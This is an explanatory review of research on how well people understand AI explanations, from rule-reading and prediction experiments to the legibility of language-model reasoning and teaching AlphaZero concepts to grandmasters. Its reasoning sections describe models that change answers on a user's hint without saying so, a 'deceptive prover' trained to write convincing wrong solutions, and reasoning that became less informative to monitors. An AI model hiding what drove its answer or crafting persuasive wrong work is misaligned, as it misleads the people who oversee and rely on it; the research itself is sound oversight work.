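If too much information is the problem, designers need to know what kind to cut. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) gave people sets of rules that recommended meals or medicines to aliens. They chose aliens so that participants couldn't rely on what they already knew. Each question gave some facts about one alien and asked what the rules would recommend, whether a given recommendation fitted the rules, or whether changing one fact would alter the answer.

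Each extra line of rules added about one second to the time people took to answer correctly, and each newly defined concept added about six seconds. Repeating the same condition in several lines had no reliable effect.

In the experiment, people answered 8 to 13 seconds faster when the rules spelled out conditions in full wherever they applied, instead of defining a named concept and reusing it. For example, a lender's rules might define "unsettled" as having moved or changed jobs recently, and later refuse applicants who are unsettled and have high debts. Lage and colleagues suggest that the named concepts may have made the rules harder to scan. This is a difficulty for explaining a network by its internal features, because each feature is a new concept for the reader.

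None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy. The researchers told people to put accuracy before speed, so a harder set of rules mostly slowed them down. They recruited 900 people but kept only 367, mainly because the rest failed the practice questions, so the results describe people who could already apply such rules. Questions about what would happen if one fact changed were still harder than questions about what the rules recommended.

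Shorter explanations are not always better. Lage and colleagues mention a 2013 study of a recommendation system in which people needed a complete explanation to understand accurately how the system worked.

### Predicting what a model will do

Applying rules printed on the screen is a limited test, because in practice people often see explanations of a few decisions and have to work out how the model will treat the next case.

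Testing whether people can predict a model's output can easily overstate how well they understand the model. If a model labels film reviews as positive or negative and is right 81% of the time, anyone who can read the reviews will agree with it on most of them without knowing how it works. Some explanations also reveal the model's prediction. LIME, for example, displays the model's predicted probability.

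Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, guarded against both problems. They chose cases so that the model was wrong on half of them. In one test, they explained the model's outputs on one set of cases and asked students to predict its outputs on another. In a second test, they explained its output on a case and asked what it would do with an edited version. The 32 students, who had all taken a course in statistics or computer science, gave 2,166 answers. They predicted the outputs of a model that classified film reviews or one that judged whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, first without explanations and then with them.

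Two of the five kinds of explanation clearly improved people's accuracy in at least one test. LIME raised accuracy on the income model by about 11 percentage points, from an average of 71%, with a margin of error of 9 points. Showing the most similar known example raised accuracy on edited cases by between 9 and 10 points, with a margin of about 9. A combination of four methods did not clearly help in any test. The margins were wide enough that real benefits could have gone undetected. But the researchers made 20 comparisons, and about one in 20 would pass the usual test of significance by chance even if no explanation helped.

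A true explanation can fail to help people predict the next case. In one example, the film model had labelled a review positive, and a method called Anchor gave the word "bittersweet" as the reason, meaning that the model would probably label a review positive if it contained that word. The students then had to predict the label of an edited version in which "teary" replaced "bittersweet" and a few other words were changed. The explanation did not cover reviews without "bittersweet", and the model labelled this one negative. Across all the methods, only 7 of 13 answers were right after the explanations.

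Those results are from 2020, and explanation methods have multiplied since. A recent experiment suggests that faulty methods are only part of the difficulty. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 200 people with at least a bachelor's degree. Each person saw a series of wavy lines and predicted whether an AI would put each line in class A or class B. There was no real AI, so the researchers knew the rule exactly. Every line had a stretch with an added peak (class A) or an added valley (class B). The rest of the line had random peaks and valleys of about the same size, so people needed the explanation, a coloured highlight, to know where to look.

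The rule was therefore to check whether the highlighted stretch went up or down. People practised on 20 lines, seeing the right answer after each, and then predicted 20 more without feedback. For some of them, the researchers had shifted the highlight so it covered only part of the right stretch.

| How much of the highlight was in the right place | Average correct predictions out of 20 | People who could name the right pattern afterwards |
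|---|---|---|
| 100% | 13.8 | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 12.5 | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 10.9 | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 10.5 | 2 of 48 |

When the highlight was only 70% correct, people's accuracy was about 15 percentage points lower than with a perfect one (the plausible range is 7 to 22). Nobody got more than 15 out of 20, where guessing would give 10. Accuracy did not fall measurably further when the highlight was 55% correct. The results were inconclusive on whether a highlight that was 85% correct was worse than a perfect one. Researchers often compare methods by their fidelity, but this experiment suggests that people may not benefit from higher fidelity if the explanation is still badly wrong.

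Even with perfect highlights, people either did very well or did little better than guessing, and Baer and colleagues could not say why. This may be partly because a highlight is an outcome-based explanation, which shows where the reason for one decision lies but leaves the reader to work out the rule. The rules about aliens were logic-based, and people who had passed the practice questions mostly applied them correctly. The comparison is loose because the tasks differed in other ways and some lines were probably ambiguous even to someone who knew the rule.

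People use highlights and scores in different ways. *CoAX* (2026) describes how 20 undergraduates learned to predict an AI from scores that ranked the importance of each input. Some recalled earlier cases with similar values for the most important inputs. Others estimated which way each input pushed the decision and added up the effects in their heads. Some ignored the input values and memorised patterns in the scores, which can't work well because an input's importance depends on its value. A loan officer doing this might learn that the model refuses people whenever "income" tops the list, without checking whether the income was high or low.

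Other recent results are mixed. Earlier studies had found benefits from counterfactual explanations naming a single value that would change the model's output, such as an income $5,000 higher. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) compared these with importance scores, counterfactual ranges and no explanation, and did not confirm those benefits. *Comparables XAI* (2026) reports that users gained a more accurate understanding from a different method, which shows them similar cases and adjusts for the differences, much as an estate agent might price a house by its neighbours.

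### Do people decide better?

Suppose doctors make the right diagnosis 70% of the time alone, 80% with an AI's advice, and 81% with its advice and an explanation. A study that compared only the first and last figures would find an 11-point improvement, and readers might credit the explanation with all of it.

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) is a meta-analysis of 27 articles about tasks in which people choose between fixed options. People who had an AI and an explanation did better than people who had no help (4,589 participants). Compared with AI advice alone, adding explanations produced a small gain (7,706 participants).

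Haag also rated how likely each study was to be biased by its methods or reporting, and the studies with a higher risk tended to report larger gains. The true benefit of explanations may therefore be smaller than the average. Explanations can also help in some settings and do harm in others, which an average would not show. Haag found no significant difference between importance scores, counterfactuals and similar examples.

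Individual studies sometimes find that one type of explanation works best. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes an experiment by Chen and colleagues in which only similar examples improved people's performance on both income data and text. People who saw the important inputs highlighted did worse than the control group on the income data but better on the text. Such differences between tasks may explain why no type of explanation stands out across 27 articles.

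Explanations may add so little partly because they persuade people whether or not the advice is good. The survey *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes research in which explanations by rules and by examples often led people to rely more on an AI, even when it was wrong, and neither kind significantly improved their performance. But Baer and colleagues cite several other studies in which explanations made people less likely to accept bad advice.

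Wrong explanations do more obvious damage. *Imperfections of XAI* (2025), an experiment with 136 people, found that incorrect explanations affected both how much people relied on an AI and how well they performed with it. Baer and colleagues describe a study in which people classified architectural styles with help from an AI that gave explanations in words. Those who had received incorrect explanations did worse at the task when they later worked alone, evidently because they had learned something false from the explanations.

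### The feeling of understanding

Researchers cannot just ask people whether an explanation helped. Hase and Bansal had students rate each explanation from 1 to 7 for how well it showed why the system "thought what it did", but the ratings did not predict whether a student would get the next question right. For the film reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of somewhere between −3 and +5 percentage points. Students gave the combination of four methods some of the highest ratings, although it had no clear effect on their predictions.

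In the first apartment experiment, people were more confident in the simple, visible model than in the hidden one with eight variables, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not follow its predictions any more closely. The difference in confidence did not appear in the second experiment, so it may have been due to chance.

Baer and colleagues found that people's ratings of their own understanding matched their accuracy only when the highlights were fully correct, so people shown misplaced highlights could not judge whether they had understood. This matters because nobody tells users outside an experiment how accurate an explanation is. When asked what pattern the AI had used, some people who had predicted it well named the wrong one. Others wrote only that it looked at the highlighted areas, which repeats the explanation without giving a rule.

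*Explanation Navigator* (2026) shows in more detail how a false sense of understanding can arise. People usually read explanations of a model's decisions about applicants correctly, but then inferred what the explanations left out. Four people saw that an input had counted against an applicant and inferred which way the applicant should change it, which the explanation didn't support. Under the real lender's rule about time at an address, an applicant who was told that her one year there had lowered her score would have lowered it further by staying another year.

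Everyone in the study also tried to judge how important inputs were from curves that only showed how the prediction changed as one input varied. People assumed that what held for one applicant would hold for others, a habit Selbst and Barocas had warned about. They made these inferences because they needed the missing information and could try to work it out from the explanation, not because they were careless.

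### Explanations that fit what people already believe

Selbst and Barocas claim that people judge a model's rules by whether they can tell a sensible story about them. If so, we would expect people to accept plausible explanations that are false and reject strange ones that are true. A direct test would vary truth and plausibility separately. Some people would see a true and familiar reason for refusing credit, such as missed payments, and others would see a true but strange one, such as the applicant's web browser. Two more groups would see reasons that the model hadn't used, one familiar and one strange. If plausibility mattered more than truth, people would trust the false explanation about missed payments more than the true one about the browser.

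A thorough test would also have to distinguish two ways an explanation can go wrong. It may misrepresent the model, as the shifted highlights did, or it may accurately describe a bad rule the model has learned, such as the asthma rule. A reader with good intuition could catch the bad rule but would have no way of knowing that a sensible-sounding explanation had nothing to do with the model.

None of the experiments described here has all four groups. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* reports the closest result. Explanations made little difference to people's trust when a system's decision matched what they expected, but a moderately detailed explanation raised their trust when the decision went against their expectations. This fits the idea that people supply their own reasons for a decision they agree with and only need an explanation for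 one they don't. But the experiment varied whether people expected the decision, not whether the reason made sense, which is what Selbst and Barocas's claim is about.

Evidence on how false explanations affect trust is mixed. Baer and colleagues cite three studies in which explanations raised trust even when they were incorrect, and two in which nonsensical or inaccurate ones lowered it. The results could differ because the incorrect explanations that raised trust sounded more plausible, but many other differences between the studies could also account for them.

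A rule that is correct but looks strange may put people off. In the apartment experiments, the model with eight variables had a negative weight for the total number of rooms, which corrected for bedrooms and bathrooms having already been counted. The weight was reasonable, but at first sight it seems to mean that more rooms make an apartment cheaper. People who could see all eight weights strayed furthest from the model's predictions, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the odd weight may have been the reason. They didn't test this, and eight numbers may simply have been too many.

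Evidence is thin partly because careful experimenters try to keep prior beliefs out. They use tasks about aliens or meaningless curves so that people have to rely on the explanation, which lets them measure how well people follow its logic. But Selbst and Barocas think people rely mostly on prior beliefs when they judge real models.

### Would experts with more time do better?

Most of these participants were members of the public or students, and they had very little time. Half of the people who studied the wavy lines finished within about 12 minutes. The models were also tiny. People who struggled with an apartment model that has eight weights would be unlikely to find a lender's model with 45,150 easier. A professional who uses the same model every day might do far better than these participants, but most of the experiments can't show whether this is true.

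Some evidence suggests that expertise helps. In a bird identification study described by Baer and colleagues, incorrect explanations made people less accurate, and accuracy fell most among non-experts, who are less able to check an explanation against the bird. Practice also helps. In a pilot for the third apartment experiment, people who could see the two weights began to make first guesses closer to the model's predictions, before seeing those predictions, presumably because they had learned how much weight the model gave to bathrooms. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues that explanations may help people learn which features to attend to. Such benefits could take much longer to appear than an online experiment lasts.

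Training people does not guarantee that explanations will help them. Hase and Bansal tested their students in person and screened out those who had misunderstood the method, and most explanations still had no clear effect. The graduate students who judged the snow classifier did much better with explanations, but the classifier's fault was easy to see. Lage and colleagues cite a 2015 study in a clinical setting in which very detailed explanations raised trust but also made people rely on the system too much. With short explanations or none, people relied on the system less but also trusted it less.

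Experts may also need explanations for different purposes. In *A Human-Centered Agenda for Intelligible Machine Learning*, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach write that an applicant may want to know what to change, while a data scientist looking for faults may have little use for that information. They argue that researchers should test each method on its intended users and for those users' purposes. The studies with chess grandmasters described in a later section come closer to doing this than any experiment with apartment prices.

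The researchers who ran the apartment experiments, experts themselves, made good use of a visible model. They read its weights, saw that it added $350,000 to the price for every bathroom, and used this to invent an apartment that it would badly overprice. They say this would have been harder with a hidden model. Unlike their participants, they were looking for a fault and didn't have to estimate a price. They also knew, as anyone would, that a third bathroom is of little use in a one-bedroom apartment.

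## Whether people can read the reasoning that language models write

The models in those experiments came with numbers, highlights or a few similar cases. Many current language models write something that looks much more like a human explanation. Before they answer, they write intermediate reasoning in ordinary words. They restate the problem, try an approach, express doubt about the result and start again. This text can be very long. *ReTrace* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) cites a small model that wrote an average of more than 15,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per maths question.

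Reasoning that a model writes before it answers is more likely to be genuine than the false account Claude gave of its addition, which came after the answer. Each new word depends on the text before it, so a model that has written that a baker made 36 muffins in the morning and 18 in the afternoon can use both numbers to work out the total. But the network does a great deal of calculation to choose each word, and none of that appears in the text.

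### Legible and faithful

Reasoning is *legible* if a reader can follow and check it, and *faithful* if it reflects the computation that produced the answer. A text can easily be one without the other.

Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution*, used a test that shows how readable reasoning can mislead. They asked a model a question, then asked it again with an added line in which the user says he thinks the answer is A. Suppose the model switches to A, and its reasoning argues for A from the facts of the question without mentioning the user's opinion. A reader would find the argument perfectly clear and get the wrong idea of why the model chose A. When Qwen3-14B changed its answer, it cited the hint in 57% to 76% of cases, depending on the set of questions. (These figures are rough, since the researchers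 searched for particular words, and a model may change its answer on a second try for reasons unconnected with the hint.)

Text that people can't read can still affect a model's answer. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, reproduce a passage of GPT-5's internal reasoning that includes the fragments "But forging above" and "Ear illusions" just before a remark about the final steps of some code. They also cite a 2025 paper by A. Jose in which removing the unreadable parts of models' reasoning made them considerably less accurate, so the models were apparently using text that meant nothing to a person.

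### Why training can make reasoning harder to read

One way to train a model to reason is to give it worked solutions to copy. Training then scores every word, so the model loses points if it strays far from the way those solutions read. The other way is reinforcement learning. The model writes its own solution, and a program compares only the final answer with the known one:

reward = 1 if the final answer is right, 0 if it is wrong

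A clear solution and a garbled one get the same reward if both end in the right number, so this rule neither encourages nor discourages unreadable text.

Sullivan and Koller give examples from a small model they trained this way. In one question, a man adopts a dog and takes it to a groomer, who charges $100 less a 30% discount. The model wrote that the total cost of the dog was $100, took off $30 and concluded that the grooming cost $70. The answer is right, but the question never says what the dog cost. In another case, the model had to find 2 fewer than 25 and wrote "2 - 25 = 23". A person can work out that it should have written "25 - 2 = 23", but the equation it wrote is false.

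They call this kind of change *language drift* and define it mathematically:

drift = the average of ln(people's probability ÷ the model's probability), taken over the texts that people would write

Suppose people word a step in one of two ways, each half the time. The drift then depends on how often the model uses each wording.

| Model uses wording A | Model uses wording B | Drift |
|---|---|---|
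| 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 90% | 10% | 0.51 |
| 99% | 1% | 1.61 |
| 100% | never | infinite |

Sullivan and Koller prove three things about this measure. Training a model to copy worked solutions limits drift, because the model has to keep fitting those solutions at least as well as it did at the start, but rewarding it for right answers does not. Any limit on drift also limits the reward a model can earn, which they take to mean that developers cannot keep reasoning readable without giving up some performance.

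The third proof is weaker than it sounds. To earn the highest possible reward, a model must always give the right answer. People sometimes give wrong ones, so a model that never does has infinite drift even if its reasoning is in flawless English. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift in their proof can come from the answers alone. They reply that if a model reasoned like a typical person but gave right answers to problems that defeat most people, its reasoning wouldn't support its answers, so its words must have changed their meaning. But the model could instead write an argument that few people would think of but many could follow. Sullivan and Koller have not yet tested this theorem in an experiment, though they point to one practical case that fits it. DeepSeek's R1-Zero model mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, and a penalty for doing so made the text more readable but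 hurt performance.

The other two proofs are about what training permits, so we can't use them to predict how much drift will occur. Sullivan and Koller suspect that drift occurs mainly when a task is new to the model, since a model that can already do the task only has to draw on habits it has. To test this, they trained three small models on school maths problems, each five times by copying and five times by reward. Then they cut off the models' reasoning at ten points, from the start to 90% of the way through, and had three other small models guess the eventual answer without seeing the question.

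| Model | Right before training (first or last answer given) | Right after training by reward | Right after training by copying | Legibility of reward-trained reasoning compared with copied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 8% | 23% | 32% | −0.24 |
| Gemma | 3% | 12% | 24% | −0.17 |
| Qwen | 61% | 79% | 63% | +0.02 |

Qwen could already solve most of the problems, and much of its apparent improvement came from learning to stop after its answer instead of inventing another question. Its reasoning was about equally easy to follow after either kind of training. Llama and Gemma had far more to learn, and the guessing models did worse with the reasoning these two wrote after training with reward, even when Sullivan and Koller compared versions with similar accuracy. The pattern fits their hypothesis, but with three models and one set of problems, some other difference between Qwen and the other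 two could explain it.

They also had versions of the same model, trained with different random seeds, read each other's reasoning. For Llama and Gemma, this worked less well after training by reward than after copying, which suggests that the runs had diverged from one another. A second model trained the same way may therefore interpret the first model's reasoning poorly.

The drift in these small models was mild, and no people took part in the tests. Training on worked solutions didn't guarantee sensible reasoning either. One Gemma model trained this way wrote that 15 − 15 = 5. As for the largest models, OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its newest model's written reasoning had become less informative to monitors, which read this reasoning to check what a model is doing.

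### Whether a weaker model can continue the reasoning

A very capable model may skip a step that a weaker reader needs. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, looked for this in 84,396 pieces of reasoning from 12 open models. The problems came from competition maths, graduate-level science and law-school logic tests. The researchers took reasoning that had led to a right answer, gave weaker models longer and longer opening parts of it, and recorded whether they could reach the right answer from each one. Each reasoning model's main score is the average accuracy of the weaker models across all lengths.

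| Model | Its own accuracy | Rank for brevity (1 = shortest) | Rank for helping weaker models (1 = best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 4 | 11 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 10 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 11 | 3 |
| Magistral-Small | 62% | 2 | 12 |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58% | 12 | 2 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 49% | 1 | 7 |

Roytburg and colleagues conclude that the best-performing models rank lowest for legibility. That is true of GPT-OSS-120B, but Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, which tied for third-highest accuracy, ranked first and third for legibility. The legibility score was more strongly correlated with length (+0.68) than with accuracy (−0.39). OpenReasoning-32B wrote about eight times as much as Gemma-3-12B, and the longer reasoning gave the weaker models more text to use. Length doesn't fully explain the ranking, which stayed fairly similar after the researchers adjusted for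 it.

They also asked weak models to judge whether solutions were correct. On maths questions, the weak models raised fewer false alarms about reasoning from models with high legibility scores. On science questions, this relationship disappeared once the researchers adjusted for length. Their explanation is that a small model can redo a line of algebra but may not know whether a claim about chemistry is true. Human readers have the same difficulty. A patient might follow every step of an argument about her medicines without knowing whether two of them interact.

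### How people rate the text

A weak model can benefit from thousands of words of reasoning that would exhaust a person. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning did well on the test of weaker models, but people disliked it in an earlier study with different questions. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025) showed 100 people five questions about events that overlapped in time, each with an answer and some reasoning. A quarter of them saw R1's raw reasoning, another quarter saw summaries of it, a third group saw explanations that a second model had written afterward, and the rest saw short, verified reasoning that a program had assembled from the relevant facts.

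| Rating | Raw R1 reasoning | Summary | After-the-fact explanation | Verified reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could follow each step (higher is better) | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 4.84 |
| No major gaps (higher is better) | 3.33 | 4.54 | 4.26 | 4.72 |
| Mental demand (lower is better) | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |
| Frustration (lower is better) | 4.58 | 2.04 | 2.42 | 2.42 |

Before this study, Bhambri and colleagues had trained four small models on each kind of text. R1's raw reasoning produced the most accurate model in three of the four cases. The verified reasoning, which people later found easiest to follow, was among the worst for training. A developer who chose training text only by the resulting models' accuracy would therefore usually have chosen the text people found hardest to read.

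These are people's ratings of their own understanding, and in Hase and Bansal's experiment such ratings did not predict whether students could anticipate a model's next output. Nobody tested whether readers of the summaries would notice mistakes that the summaries left out. One rating, called "faithfulness", covered whether the reasoning had gaps and whether it fitted the facts in the question. Participants had no way to judge whether the reasoning reflected the model's computation.

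Felder and colleagues tested comprehension, though with only 18 people. Their system, ReTrace, uses a language model to divide raw reasoning into phases, such as breaking a problem down or checking a result, and to label and summarise each one. It shows the phases as either nested boxes or a timeline, and readers can open any part to see the original words. With either layout, people described the model's strategy more accurately than from raw text, and they felt the task took less effort.

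In an earlier trial with four experts, all four started from the summaries and looked at details selectively. One said that after reading a summary "I would just not click the other small boxes." This is a sensible way to get through 15,000 tokens, but readers who do it rely mostly on the second model's description. Felder and colleagues say that ReTrace doesn't address whether the original reasoning matches what happened inside the model.

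### Training a model against a checker

Developers could also reward a model for being readable. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues tried this at OpenAI with school maths problems in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024). They first trained a large model only to get the right answer. It came to solve each problem several times over, and its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. People had 45 seconds to decide whether a solution was correct, and they became slower and less accurate as the model's training went on.

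Kirchner and colleagues then set up a game between the large model, called the prover, and a much smaller one, called the verifier:

1. They collected solutions from the prover, half right and half wrong, and trained the verifier to give the right ones higher scores.
2. They trained the prover to play two roles. The helpful prover earned rewards for right solutions that the verifier scored highly, and the deceptive prover for wrong solutions that the verifier scored highly.
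3. They added the new solutions to the verifier's training material, so that the next verifier could learn from the tricks that had fooled the last one. Then they trained both models again from their starting points, and repeated this for several rounds.

Suppose the prover writes four solutions to a problem and the verifier's average score for them is 2. The most successful version of the reward would work like this:

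| Solution | Verifier's score | Reward in the helpful role | Reward in the deceptive role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 4 | 2 | −2 |
| Wrong | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| Right | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Wrong | 0 | −1 | −1 |

In the helpful role, the correct solution that scored only 1 is penalised as heavily as the wrong ones, whereas ordinary training would have given it full marks. This penalty discourages unconvincing solutions, and a small verifier is more likely to accept a solution whose steps it can follow.

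Over the rounds, the verifier became harder to fool. People also became faster and more accurate at checking the helpful prover's solutions, although the training had used no human judgements of readability. By the end, these solutions were as easy to check as the original model's, and more of them were right. In a pilot study that the researchers admit had design flaws, people seemed to get worse at spotting the deceptive prover's mistakes, which had become more subtle. In one example, the arithmetic was correct, but the prover had translated the problem into the wrong equation.

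A verifier about a thousandth the size of the prover worked well. One a tenth of that size made training unstable, and one as large as the prover led to accurate solutions that were hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier its own size.

Making the reasoning more readable reduced accuracy. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the accuracy of the 2024 model at 60%, compared with 80% for the one trained only to give correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues called this loss a legibility tax. They thought they might have overestimated it, because they had used the same text as both the model's working and its explanation to the reader.

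### Avoiding the loss of accuracy

Kim and Lee separated solving problems from making the solutions checkable. They trained one model, the solver, only to get right answers, and then didn't train it further. A second model, the translator, learned to rewrite the solver's solutions so that a small verifier could check them. The solver got 57.0% of the test problems right, and the translated solutions were right 56.9% of the time. A single model trained with roughly the 2024 method got 22.3% right. Part of that difference may instead be because the single model couldn't work on a problem before writing its solution.

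The paper calls the translator faithful because its final answer matched the solver's 99.8% of the time. That standard is much weaker than faithfulness in the usual sense, since a translator could discard every step of the solver's reasoning, write a different argument for the same answer and still meet it. The samples became shorter and better organised, but the translations weren't tested on people.

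The solver was wrong on 43% of the problems. In the theoretical version of Kim and Lee's game, when the solver is wrong, a faithful translator must make the best case it can for the wrong answer, just as a deceptive translator would. In training, Kim and Lee tried to discourage this by deducting points when the translator made a wrong solution look convincing. Readers would still depend on the verifier to catch wrong solutions that looked convincing despite the penalty.

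Sivakumaran and colleagues kept a single text and trained the model to write reasoning that three listener models could continue. They cut the reasoning off a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through, had each listener continue from each point, and rewarded the model whenever a listener reached the same answer it had. When they trained Qwen3-14B, one of the listeners was also Qwen3-14B. After this training alone, another model scored Qwen3-14B's reasoning as more legible, but its accuracy fell by 3.2 percentage points on average. They then added a separate stage that trained only the final answers. The combined method raised accuracy by 1.8 percentage points over the original model, and the model cited hints 2.5 percentage points more often when its answer changed.

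The legibility score rose only from 93.2 to 94.1, and no people read the results. Training for right answers alone had lowered it by two points. Accuracy and legibility can therefore improve together, at least slightly, but much unfaithful reasoning remained. On the hardest set of questions, the trained model still failed to cite the hint in about 41% of the cases where its answer changed.

The researchers also tried rewarding the model directly for mentioning hints. It mentioned them much more often, but it became less accurate and did worse on two other tests of faithfulness: it was more likely to reach its answer before finishing its reasoning, and less likely to be thrown off by mistakes the researchers had inserted into that reasoning. A developer could easily mistake the more frequent mentions for a sign that the model's reasoning had become more faithful in general.

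### A second account to trust

A readable translation works best when the reader can check the answer. For example, where the model wrote "2 - 25 = 23", a translator could write 25 − 2 = 23, and anyone could confirm that 23 is right. Kirchner and colleagues say that legible solutions let people check correctness while "ignoring how the prover reasoned about it". In mathematics, software can sometimes check a proof that nobody can read. But the reader of the translation would learn nothing more about the original model, and the translation would have removed the only sign that the model's text had gone wrong.

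Suppose a lender's model writes several pages of barely readable text and refuses an applicant, and a translator turns this into a clear paragraph about missed payments. The applicant can't work out the correct decision for herself, as she could with a sum, and she can't tell from the paragraph whether the missed payments were the real reason. The paragraph is a post hoc explanation and, as with a simplified copy of a model, making it simpler can make it less faithful. By Kim and Lee's measure, it would count as faithful as long as it ended in a refusal.

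So for decisions like this one, a translation mostly adds a second account that people have to trust. It could still be useful if researchers tested it against the raw reasoning. They could insert a mistake into the reasoning and see whether the translation showed it, or remove a fact the reasoning relied on and see whether the translation still cited it. None of these studies did that. Such tests would also show only that the translation matched the raw reasoning. If a model changed its answer because of a user's hint and left the hint out of its reasoning, an accurate translation would leave it out too.

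## Teaching chess grandmasters concepts found in AlphaZero

A written account of a model's reasoning only helps people who can check it or have good grounds to trust it. Researchers can instead show people a model's decisions and test whether they then make similar decisions in new cases. Chess suits this kind of test because programs play far better than people and may have found ideas that people have missed, and because experts with decades of practice can try to learn those ideas.

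AlphaZero, a chess program from DeepMind, learned only by playing against itself. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found that its network nevertheless represented many concepts that human players use. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts in AlphaZero that people don't have, and tried to teach them to four of the world's best players.

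### Finding a concept in the network

AlphaZero has two parts. A neural network takes a position as input, suggests moves and estimates who will win. A search program uses the network to explore many sequences of moves and replies, and AlphaZero plays the first move of the best sequence it finds.

For every position, each layer of the network produces a list of numbers. Schut and colleagues represent a concept as a direction, which is another list of the same length. To measure how strongly a position shows the concept, they multiply the two lists item by item and add up the results. Other researchers represent internal features in language and image networks in much the same way.

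Suppose the lists had only three numbers. The network's state might be (2, 5, 1) two moves into the sequence that AlphaZero chose, and (2, 3, 4) two moves into a weaker sequence. The direction (0, 1, 0) gives these states scores of 5 and 3, so it could represent something that AlphaZero chose its moves to bring about.

The researchers searched for a direction that scores the chosen sequence above the weaker ones at every step. For plans that aim to prevent something, such as the loss of a piece, they reversed the comparison. Many directions may pass this test for a single position, so they picked the one whose numbers had the smallest sum of absolute values, which tends to leave most of the numbers at zero.

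The researchers started with positions from AlphaZero's own games where two versions of it disagreed about the best move. One version was rated 75 points higher, so it would be expected to score about 61% of the points in a match between them. Choosing the best move in these positions likely depends on something AlphaZero learned late in training, after the basics.

They searched two of AlphaZero's later layers. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) give some reason to expect unfamiliar concepts in later layers. In a different chess network, they found human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85% accuracy in early layers, but only 50% to 65% in deeper ones. They think the network's representations become alien to people as they get deeper, though later layers might also just drop information that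 is no longer needed to choose a move.

### Discarding most of the candidates

A direction found this way might apply to only one position or represent an idea that every chess player already knows, so Schut and colleagues used two filters to remove such directions.

The first tested whether a concept could be taught. For the student, they used an early version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained this student on some of those positions and the final version's moves in them, then tested it on others. They also trained a student on random positions from AlphaZero's games, to check that the concept's positions taught more than general practice did.

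After 50 passes through a small set of positions, the students matched a level that took AlphaZero between 10,000 and 250,000 rounds of ordinary training to reach. But students trained on a concept's positions also improved more on random positions than students who had practised on random positions, so the lessons evidently taught them something beyond the one concept.

The second filter was for novelty. Schut and colleagues found the main directions in which the network's states vary, separately for grandmasters' games and AlphaZero's games. They then tried to rebuild each concept from a limited number of directions from each set. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's set gave the closer match however many directions they allowed.

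The teachability stage removed 97.6% of the candidates, and the novelty filter removed 27.1% of the rest, leaving about 17 of every 1,000.

The filter for "novel" concepts can show that a concept fits AlphaZero's games better than human ones, but it can't show that no person has ever thought of it. The researchers passed both sets of games through AlphaZero's network, which had learned only from games like its own. The network might therefore represent AlphaZero's games in more varied ways even if they contained no new ideas.

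### The grandmasters' scores

Each of the four players had won a world championship of some kind, in classical chess, fast chess or women's chess. The study had three phases:

1. The player tried to find the best move in 12 or 16 puzzles, with four puzzles for each of three or four concepts.
2. The player studied the same puzzles together with AlphaZero's solutions, which showed the moves it expected from both sides.
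3. The player tried a new set of puzzles that illustrated the same concepts.

The researchers divided the puzzles between the first and third phases at random. They did not describe the concepts to the players or tell them which puzzles shared a concept. A player's answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, adds that the right move with the wrong reasoning did not count.

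| Player | Correct before studying AlphaZero's solutions | Correct afterwards, on new puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the grandmasters got 13 of 52 puzzles right before the lessons and 24 of 51 right afterward. Everyone improved, but they still disagreed with AlphaZero on more than half of the puzzles.

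### A bishop takes a detour

In one puzzle, White has to decide where to move a bishop. The grandmaster moved it to a useful square near the centre, as most strong players would. AlphaZero moved it further forward, to a square where a Black pawn could attack it. In AlphaZero's predicted continuation, the pawn advances and the bishop retreats to the square the grandmaster had chosen.

The detour leaves the board exactly as it would have been after the grandmaster's move, except that one Black pawn, which was helping to shelter Black's king, has moved forward a square. A few moves later, White gives up its queen for a knight and a bishop, although players usually value a queen at 9 points and those two pieces at 6 combined. No quick checkmate follows. White goes on bringing out its other pieces and has the better position because Black's king is exposed. If the pawn had stayed where it was,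 White would be losing.

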